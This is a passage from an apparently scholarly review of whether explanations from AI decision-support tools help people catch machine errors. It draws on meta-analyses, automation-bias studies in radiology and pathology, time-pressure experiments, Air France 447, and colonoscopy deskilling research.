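A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually by putting them on a common scale. The analyses here divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The result is called *g* if it is corrected for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average score was half a standard deviation higher than the other's.

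Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people did better with explained advice than with no advice, in an analysis of 4,589 participants. A separate analysis of 7,706 participants compared explained advice with advice alone and found small additional gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies at higher risk of bias, meaning that their design or reporting could have distorted the result, tended to report larger gains.

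*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier and smaller analysis, pooled 16 studies of yes-or-no decisions. People performed 0.48 standard deviations better with explained advice than with no advice (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.75), but only 0.09 better than with unexplained advice (−0.01 to 0.18). The advantage over unexplained advice was 0.38 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.07 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under both conditions, because they might improve through practice. The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues had that design.

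The broadest evidence on human-AI teams comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. Its October 2026 edition pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots. People working with AI did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) for synergy across 171 effect sizes.

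The same researchers did a conventional meta-analysis in 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, which makes the pattern more credible. The automation is a reason for some caution about the new figures, because the researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger augmentation.

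Vaccaro and colleagues also found more augmentation in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is compatible with Haag's small effect because the comparisons differ. Haag compared explained advice with the same kind of advice without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each team with people working alone, then tested whether the gap was wider in experiments with explanations than in those without. The two groups of experiments may also differ in their tasks, participants or AI systems. For example, augmentation was greater where the AI was better than people, so if stronger systems give explanations more often, explanations will appear to help even if they do nothing.

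Persuasion could produce the same association. When the machine is better than the person, explanations that make her accept more of its advice, right or wrong, will raise her score, as in the example of the obedient dermatologist. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons between experiments exploratory and did not correct for how many they made. Haag's comparison is more informative for premise 1, and it is consistent with at most a small average benefit.

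### Feedback, and experiments nobody could pass

Average results may hide conditions under which explanations work well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think one such condition is outcome feedback. People who see the AI's reasons and then learn the right answer can find out which reasons accompany mistakes, but without that feedback they can learn only which reasons sound convincing.

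They went back to the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants had received feedback. Only ten had provided it. The table shows their estimates of synergy, each with the range that, under their model, has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
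| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues estimated the difference between feedback and no feedback at 0.60 (0 to 0.94) in experiments with explanations. They found no sign that feedback mattered in experiments without explanations. The direction of the effects stayed the same when they adjusted, one at a time, for the other factors examined in the 2024 meta-analysis.

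The negative figure is better supported. Teams given explanations without feedback tended to do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and the interval excludes zero. The positive figure, for explanations with feedback, rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so people who received feedback also did different tasks with different machines from those who did not. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

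The positive figure for studies that combine explanations with feedback doesn't show that the explanations contributed to it. Only four of the ten studies with feedback included explanations, and one of those was by Bansal and colleagues. The teams in that study achieved synergy, but they did just as well with a confidence score and no explanation. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which people and the machine were equally good, which gives a team more room to outperform both.

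Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, raise a more basic objection to the pessimistic findings. As Berger and colleagues summarise it, many experiments gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the right answer. For example, a participant might have to predict whether a defendant will reoffend after seeing the machine's prediction and learning that it depended on two earlier convictions. If nobody tells her how often the machine is right or how strongly earlier convictions predict reoffending, she can only guess how much weight to give the advice, and it would be unfair to call a wrong guess a bias.

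Guo and colleagues found a related problem in Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews. The machine was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from adding human judgement, so the experiment could hardly have produced synergy, whatever explanations it used. Still, participants who saw the machine's overall accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than those who saw a heatmap of influential words.

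The objection is a good reason not to conclude that people can't use explanations, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to install such a system. Many workplaces put people at the same disadvantage as these experiments did. A dermatologist who sends a patient home with a harmless-looking mole gets no feedback, and she may not know how accurate the software is on patients like hers. The results without feedback may therefore be a better guide to how explanations would work in such workplaces. Bansal's participants did learn the right answer after every item, and explanations still helped them no more than a confidence score did.

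### What it takes to beat both partners

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out mathematically when a team achieves synergy, meaning that it outperforms both the human and the machine. If a doctor never abandons an answer on which she and the machine agree, only their disagreements can make a difference. The team then beats the machine if the doctor is right more often than wrong when she keeps her own answer. It beats the doctor if the machine is right more often than wrong when she switches to its answer.

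In practice, doctors sometimes abandon their answer even when the AI gave the same one. The surplus of good decisions in disagreements must also make up for any net loss in those cases.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to data from seven clinical studies in which doctors wrote down a diagnosis, saw the machine's advice and then decided. In three studies, the doctors and the machine achieved synergy. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who kept their own diagnosis against its advice were wrong more often than right. The data on knee scans and on video clips of bowel lesions show the contrast.

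| | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, machine wrong: doctor kept her answer | 202 | 954 |
| Doctor right, machine wrong: doctor switched | 21 | 540 |
| Doctor wrong, machine right: doctor kept her answer | 238 | 251 |
| Doctor wrong, machine right: doctor switched | 46 | 827 |
| Accuracy of doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of machine alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 77% | 80% |

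In all four failures, doctors got more cases wrong by keeping a wrong diagnosis than by deferring to a wrong machine. The radiologists reading knee scans, for example, gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in only 9% of the cases where they could have done so, but they accepted the machine's help in only 16% of the cases where they needed it. Rejection of correct advice fits these counts better than the "dominance trap" described by Campagner and colleagues, in which a strong machine weakens people's ability to correct it. Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the machine's advice keeps a doctor from agreeing without thinking, but it may also make her reluctant to change her mind.

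The endoscopists followed wrong advice far more often, in 36% of the cases they had initially judged correctly. They still performed better than they had without advice, and better than the AI alone, because they accepted correct advice in 77% of the cases they had initially judged wrongly. Low overreliance alone is therefore not evidence of good judgement, since a doctor can achieve it by ignoring the AI.

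None of this analysis isolates the effect of explanations, but it does show that they would have to help people judge who is right when they and the AI disagree. Campagner and colleagues warn that explanations can make people defer more to the AI, and suggest using them to show how reliable an individual answer is or what else it could be. Bansal and colleagues had already tried explaining the second most likely answer, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

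### What premise 1 needs

Explanations can help people tell good advice from bad, but only under certain conditions. People must be able to check the explanation against something other than the AI's output, and with less effort than doing the whole task themselves. When the advice is wrong, the explanation must also contain a flaw they can see. This was always the case in the maze experiments, but a diagnostic system that misreads an image may give an explanation as plausible as usual. People also need enough knowledge to recognise the flaw and enough at stake to look for it. Feedback on outcomes probably helps them learn which explanations to doubt, but the evidence for that is still correlational.

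A direct test would randomly assign people to receive advice with or without an explanation, and with or without feedback. It would report how many of the machine's errors each group caught and how much of its correct advice each group rejected. It would also need to run much longer than usual. Of the 370 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues re-examined, 332 came from single-session studies, and all came from laboratories or online settings. The median participant completed 30 trials. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. There is thus very little evidence on whether people who check the machine's reasons carefully after 30 cases still do so, or still can, after 10,000.

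## What high stakes do to the checking of explanations

Premise 2 is that explanations still help people tell right advice from wrong when time is short, failures are rare and losses are large. "High stakes" usually means several such conditions at once. A large possible loss gives a doctor a reason to read an explanation carefully, but most of the other conditions take away her reason to read it, the time to do so, or the knowledge she needs to judge it.

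Few experiments can reproduce all the conditions of high-stakes work, so the evidence has to come from studies that each capture one or two of them. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) describes its task as high-stakes, but its 108 participants were choosing meals in a diabetes scenario, where a mistake harmed nobody. Still, when participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 94 of 203 cases.

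### Why a large loss does not ensure careful reading

Reading an explanation takes time that a doctor could spend on something else. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, Δ*c* the amount by which reading raises her catch rate, *L* the loss from each error she misses, *t* the seconds that reading takes and *k* the cost of a second. Reading pays when

e·Δc·L > k·t

The left side is the loss that reading prevents in an average case, and the right side is the effort reading takes. The condition formalizes the trade-off that Vasconcelos and colleagues observed in their maze experiments.

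In an example with invented numbers, reading an explanation raises a doctor's chance of catching a machine error by 20 percentage points (Δc = 0.2) and takes 10 seconds, with each second valued at 0.1. Each missed error causes a loss of 1,000. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, reading prevents an average loss of 2 per case and takes time worth 1, so it is worthwhile. If a better machine is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, reading prevents an average loss of 0.4 for the same time. A doctor who goes by this calculation stops reading when the error rate falls below 0.5%, although each missed error still causes a loss of 1,000.

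The better machine still lowers the average loss. Suppose the doctor catches 40% of errors without reading the explanation and 60% after reading it. With the first machine she reads the explanations, and the combined loss from errors and reading time is 5 per case. With the second, better machine she doesn't read them, and the loss is 1.2. But she misses 60% of the second machine's errors, compared with 40% of the first machine's.

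The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays constant. If a new camera raises it to 5%, reading would prevent a loss of 10 per case at a cost of 1. A doctor who stopped reading because the machine was so good may not find out that the error rate has risen. The table shows how each condition affects the calculation.

| Condition | Effect on the calculation | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
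| Large or irreversible loss | Raises L | More reason to read |
| Little time | Raises k, and may leave fewer than t seconds | Less reading, or none |
| Rare failures | Lower e | Less reason to read, and less practice at spotting errors |
| Late or missing feedback | Leaves e and Δc unknown | People cannot learn which explanations to doubt |
| Situations unlike the training data | Raise e without warning, and may lower Δc | More reason to read, but the explanation may be as unreliable as the answer |
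| Personal liability | Replaces L with the loss to the person deciding | Depends on which mistakes bring blame |

### When time is short

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines power grid operators' "Last Time To Decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. An overloaded line, for example, heats up and expands until it disconnects automatically. If that will happen in ten minutes and the remedy takes seven, the operator has three minutes to understand the problem, read the AI's recommendation, check the reasons and compare alternatives. Even a good explanation is useless to her if it takes four minutes to check.

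The form of an explanation strongly affects how long people take to decide. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind? (2025)* measured how long people took to reconsider a decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. Compared with a suggestion alone, highlighted features made them take 1.9 times as long, a bar chart 3.2 times and a text 4.0 times. *Less or More (2025)* found that structured explanations delayed people less than unstructured ones on very small screens.

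People in the first of these experiments also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first decision as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save time if agreement usually means that both are right, but it also means that people spend the least time on an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how time pressure affects people's reliance on AI advice. Online participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens based on their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a medicine that worked but was second-best 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it, and participants could check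 this against the rules. Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, while others had to give their own answer first. Half of the 316 participants also saw a timer counting down from 60 seconds for each alien. The numbers turned red at zero, but participants could continue.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per case, no timer | Seconds per case, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
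|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Choosing the best medicine scores 1 and the second-best 0.5, and overreliance is the share of imperfect advice that people followed. When the advice was shown first, the timer raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. Yet people's scores hardly fell, while people without AI did much worse under time pressure. Time pressure made the AI more useful, but it also made people more likely to accept its errors. A hospital that measured only average performance would see that the AI helped more but miss the rise in overreliance.

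The experiment shows that an explanation people can check is not enough to protect them when they are in a hurry. Everyone who received advice also received explanations, so we can't tell whether advice alone would have done better or worse. Even careful checking of the explanation might not have helped with the second-best medicines, since the reasoning behind them was correct. Participants had to look for a better option that the explanation did not mention.

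An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. The researchers found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure, but they noticed that people who had worked with the timer kept up their fast pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If professionals do the same, a busy winter could change how a department reads explanations in the spring, but a 20-minute session can't establish that.

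In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI that displayed its estimate, the cells it had detected and typical examples to explain its reasoning. They had only ten seconds for half of the images.

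With unlimited time, the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.57 to their own earlier estimate and 0.41 to the AI's. With ten seconds, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The AI reduced the experts' average error, but the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test and a threshold that matters for treatment. Experts followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong one in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, and from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29.

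There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. The estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases are too few to be sure of the difference. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of cases they have, not from a clock on each one. The 7% isn't comparable with the overreliance rates in the alien experiment because it is a share of all estimates, not of the cases where the advice was wrong.

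### When failures are rare

Rare events are hard to notice even when looking for them is a person's only task, and people who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

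Breast screening is also a search for rare targets. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's illustration that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer. If AI removed half of the cases as clearly normal, the share with cancer among those left for the radiologist would rise only to 0.8%.

The machine's mistakes are also rare targets. If software is wrong once in 500 cases, a radiologist checking its explanations has to go through 499 sound ones for every faulty one. Wolfe and colleagues did not study explanations, but there is no obvious reason why it should be easier to keep looking for a faulty argument than for a knife.

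Missing feedback makes failures seem rarer than they are. If an AI errs in 0.2% of cases, a doctor has a 37% chance of encountering no errors in her first 500 cases. If she learns the outcome in only one case in ten, she will handle 5,000 cases on average before she finds out about an error. By then, she will have seen thousands of cases in which reading the explanation seemed to make no difference.

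In most experiments on wrong advice, the machine makes far more errors than a clinic would tolerate. Seeing so many errors may make people more suspicious, so these experiments could underestimate how often professionals follow wrong advice from a machine they have come to trust.

### Whether duty keeps professionals careful

The break-even calculation may not seem to fit doctors and pilots. Online workers may weigh their time against their pay, but a radiologist reads every scan carefully because that is her job. Training, professional pride and concern for the patient could keep her doing so even when the expected benefit no longer justifies the effort.

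However, even experts who feel a duty to check explanations have limited time. A conscientious radiologist with 80 scans to read owes care to all 80 patients, and a minute spent checking an explanation that turns out to be sound leaves a minute less for another patient's scan. If duty were enough, experts would resist wrong advice in experiments even when checking it was tedious.

The best-known test is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

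In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with software that hospitals already use. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often radiologists in the first study rated mammograms correctly and how often those in the second were certain that a falsely marked vessel was healthy.

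| Experience | Mammograms: advice right | Mammograms: advice wrong | Brain scans: no AI | Brain scans: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, so any sense of duty they had did not fully protect them from error. Experience also helped in radiography, where *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

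The size of the effect in the mammogram study is somewhat uncertain. Radiologists did not also rate the same images without advice, so some of the gap may exist because the images with wrong suggestions were harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the study measured the response to a simulated system, not to one in use. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have weakened their sense of duty. But they knew that researchers would mark their work, which doesn't happen in routine work.

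The same problem appears in newer studies under different conditions. *AuntMinnieEurope's AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in Milan in which six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms under three successive conditions. They followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) write that, across disciplines, bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse.

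The most informative of the newer studies, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, separates false alarms from missed cancers. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with commercial software that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* summarises the results, which appeared in July 2026. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they identified) was 39%, compared with 71% without the software. When the software marked something harmless, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, so false alarms did not become more likely.

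Experienced readers could reject a wrong mark, but they were badly misled when there was no mark. The very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study also rejected false marks. An expert can check a mark by looking at the place it points to. A BI-RADS category sums up the whole image, which may be why experts found a wrong one harder to resist, although the two studies differ in many other ways. When the software misses a cancer, it gives the reader nothing to check, and better explanations of what it does find may make readers more likely to trust it when it marks nothing.

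Eye tracking showed that, for cancers the software missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This change is small next to the fall in sensitivity, so looking less closely probably explains only part of that fall. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and thought it was harmless partly because the software hadn't flagged it.

Duty may also lead people to override correct advice just to have done something. In-Mind argues that people who bear legal and ethical responsibility for a decision feel a need to contribute to it, and that approving everything a machine recommends feels wrong to them even when it would give the best results. Such overrides raise *w*, the rate of wrong overrides, in the formula for the team's error rate, but they don't necessarily raise the catch rate.

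### What liability rewards

In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested that one way to reduce automation bias is to make people feel accountable for their own decisions. They would then bear more of the loss from a wrong decision. Whether this makes them check explanations more carefully depends on which mistakes others would blame them for.

Two of the nine radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm the software had marked, even if they doubted it was there, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors became uneasy when they heard of an AI finding, and that radiologists then had to justify disagreeing with it.

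Suppose a radiologist expects 100 times as much trouble from dismissing a marked vessel that turns out to be an aneurysm as from ordering a scan that finds nothing. Ordering the scan is safer for her whenever the chance of an aneurysm is above about 1%. She may read the explanation, see that the software has mistaken a loop in the vessel for a bulge, and put the chance at 5%. She will still order the scan, so the explanation has helped her tell good advice from bad without changing what she does.

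This may also be the right decision for the patient, since a ruptured aneurysm can kill. But radiologists in the study also worried that false findings could lead to invasive procedures with their own complications. Liability distorts the decision when blame is out of proportion to harm, for example if a court would treat ignoring the AI as worse than making the same mistake without it.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar gap between judging and acting among trainee radiologists in a simulation. When the trainees chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI risk estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. They chose a wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. Whether fear of blame contributed is unknown, but an experiment that recorded only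 the category would have counted the cases where trainees changed the plan to follow the AI as successes.

### When the machine hands over

Some machines in safety-critical work act as well as advise, and return control to a person when they reach their limits. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved the joint performance of people and machine in routine operation, but worsened it when the automation failed and left people with a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

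For explanations, this suggests that it matters what work the machine leaves to the person. A grid operator who receives an analysis of which lines are close to overload still has to work out a remedy. If the system proposes a remedy and explains it, she only has to check it for faults. Checking a proposal is faster on ordinary days, but it gives her less reason to form her own plan before the system fails.

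The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how little time pilots can have when an autopilot hands control back to them. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Within a minute of the disconnection, it was entering a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

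The crew noticed early that they had lost the speed readings. The display listed several faults, but the investigators concluded that these messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Later it stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers treated measurements at very low speeds as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. Someone who did not know this rule could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

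The accident is a fair test of what an explanation could do in such a moment, although the autopilot was not AI and several other things went wrong, including the pilots' lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. A message such as "airspeed unreliable, probes probably iced" might have helped, because it is short and points to a procedure. A full account of why the autopilot had disconnected would have given the pilots more to read in a noisy cockpit. Nobody could have worked out the logic of the stall warning during the fall, so that explanation would have been useful only if the pilots had received it before the flight.

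### Explaining weaknesses beforehand

An explanation given during an emergency takes some of the operator's attention away from the emergency, and the machine may have to produce it in a situation unlike those it was built for. An explanation given beforehand avoids both problems. It describes where the machine tends to fail, so that people know when to look closely and what to do, and it does not have to justify a particular answer.

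This replaces the average error rate in the break-even calculation with separate rates for different situations. Suppose a machine is wrong in 0.2% of cases overall, but in 4% of the cases from one old scanner that supplies one image in 25. It is then wrong in only about 0.04% of the others. With the earlier numbers, reading the explanation counts as a loss of 1. It prevents an average loss of 8 in cases from the old scanner and hardly any loss in the others. A radiologist who knows about the scanner can check one case in 25 and cover about 80% of the machine's errors. If she doesn't know about it, she has only the average error rate to use, and at that rate checking isn't worthwhile.

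Some experimental evidence supports this approach. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that people performed better with an AI when its weaknesses were explained to them. The situation in such a task keeps changing while the operator acts, as it does in a control room, so the result bears more directly on premise 2 than most studies of single decisions. In-Mind also recommends that designers state a system's strengths and weaknesses, and says that technical detail about its inner workings is often unhelpful and sometimes confusing for users.

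One experiment cannot show that operators would remember a weakness for years and recognise it when it mattered. The pilots of flight 447 had a written procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the two co-pilots had not trained for it at high altitude, and the crew did not apply it. Operators probably need to practise using what they were told beforehand to be able to apply it when a real failure surprises them.

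It also covers only known weaknesses. Situations unlike the training data are dangerous partly because nobody has tested the machine in them. A vendor can still tell users what the training data contained, such as the scanners, age groups or weather conditions. A radiologist who knows that the software was not trained on images from her new scanner has a reason to distrust it before anyone has counted its errors.

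## Skill erosion and whether explanations prevent it

A radiologist who knows that her software is unreliable on images from an old scanner still has to read those images well herself. Premise 3 is that people keep enough unaided skill to judge the AI's advice and take over when it fails. Several studies have measured how people perform without AI after working with it. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the same drop in performance can have different causes.

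### Four reasons for doing worse without the machine

Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses moles less accurately with the software switched off than she did before the clinic bought it. She may have lost skill through lack of practice (skill erosion, or deskilling). A younger colleague may also do badly without the software because it did the work while he was training and he never acquired the skill (never-skilling). Either of them may have learned the software's mistakes (mis-skilling). For example, if it has flagged a certain harmless kind of mole for years, they may now find such moles suspicious too. Or their skill may be intact, but they look less carefully than they could because they are used to a prompt and none appears.

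To find out which it is, the clinic could switch the software off for several weeks and test both doctors repeatedly on moles that a pathologist has already diagnosed.

| | Before the software | First day without it | After some days without it | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing drop in attention | Good | Worse | Back to the old level | Oversights |
| Skill erosion | Good | Worse | Still worse, improves with practice | Hard or unusual cases |
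| Never-skilling | Skill never acquired | Poor | Poor until someone teaches the skill | All but the easiest cases |
| Mis-skilling | Good, or skill never acquired | Worse on certain cases | Still worse on those cases | The same as the software's |

If performance recovers within days without the aid, the problem was more likely attention than lost skill. But people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so mild erosion could also disappear quickly. The clinic would also need a comparison group that never used the software, since a change in patients or workload can look like a change in skill.

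Even a temporary drop in a doctor's performance can harm patients. If the software fails for an afternoon and she needs three days to regain her old alertness, she works through the whole outage at the lower level. The team's error rate during the outage depends on how well she works then, whatever caused the drop, but the remedy depends on the cause. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully may only need a reminder that the software is off, while one who has lost the skill needs practice.

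### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy mark anything in the video that looks like a growth. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

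Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in November and December 2021. From then on, the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system. They then compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after it.

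Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for 27.6 years on average. Before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the original rate. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

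If AI caused this fall, the randomised trials in which AI raised detection may overstate its benefit. The doctors in those trials often worked with AI on some patients and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues point out that AI may look better partly because its users had become worse at detection when working without it.

### What else could explain the fall

The researchers did not randomise the before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the study's colonoscopies before introducing AI and 1,382 afterwards, 734 of them with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

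The patients also differed. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The adjustment covers both changes. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for the reason for the procedure.

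The examinations with AI give some support to these objections. In them, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Busier schedules or healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI. However, lost skill could produce the same numbers if the AI made up for only half of it, so the comparison is inconclusive. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% was also not statistically significant after adjustment.

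Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates. This may be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good three months usually does worse in the next three. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at 0.06 per examination. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly smaller growths, although advanced ones are too rare for a study of this size to show a modest change.

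Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time. They use this to rule out natural drift in skill, but it also counts against erosion. Their explanation is that people who are used to decision support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they decide without it, which is closer to a temporary drop in performance than to a loss of skill.

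The letters that followed the study also differ on what changed. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably points out growths, doctors practise spotting them less and may give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. The study had no data on whether the doctors' attention had shifted.

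In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was running. They think doctors may be waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel wall, and that trainees may never develop the search pattern of a good endoscopist. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply that they designed their own study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions, and they want trials to determine whether the effect is real.

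### Whether the loss lasts

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. Two other relevant colonoscopy studies found no decline.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They kept a running tally of each group's results, which can reveal a gradual change that an average would hide. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived maintained a high detection rate without it, and their learning accelerated. Those with lower rates showed no significant change.

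*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre, the endoscopists were not beginners, and the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also contrasts the result with a fall in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", although all the Polish endoscopists were experienced. Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

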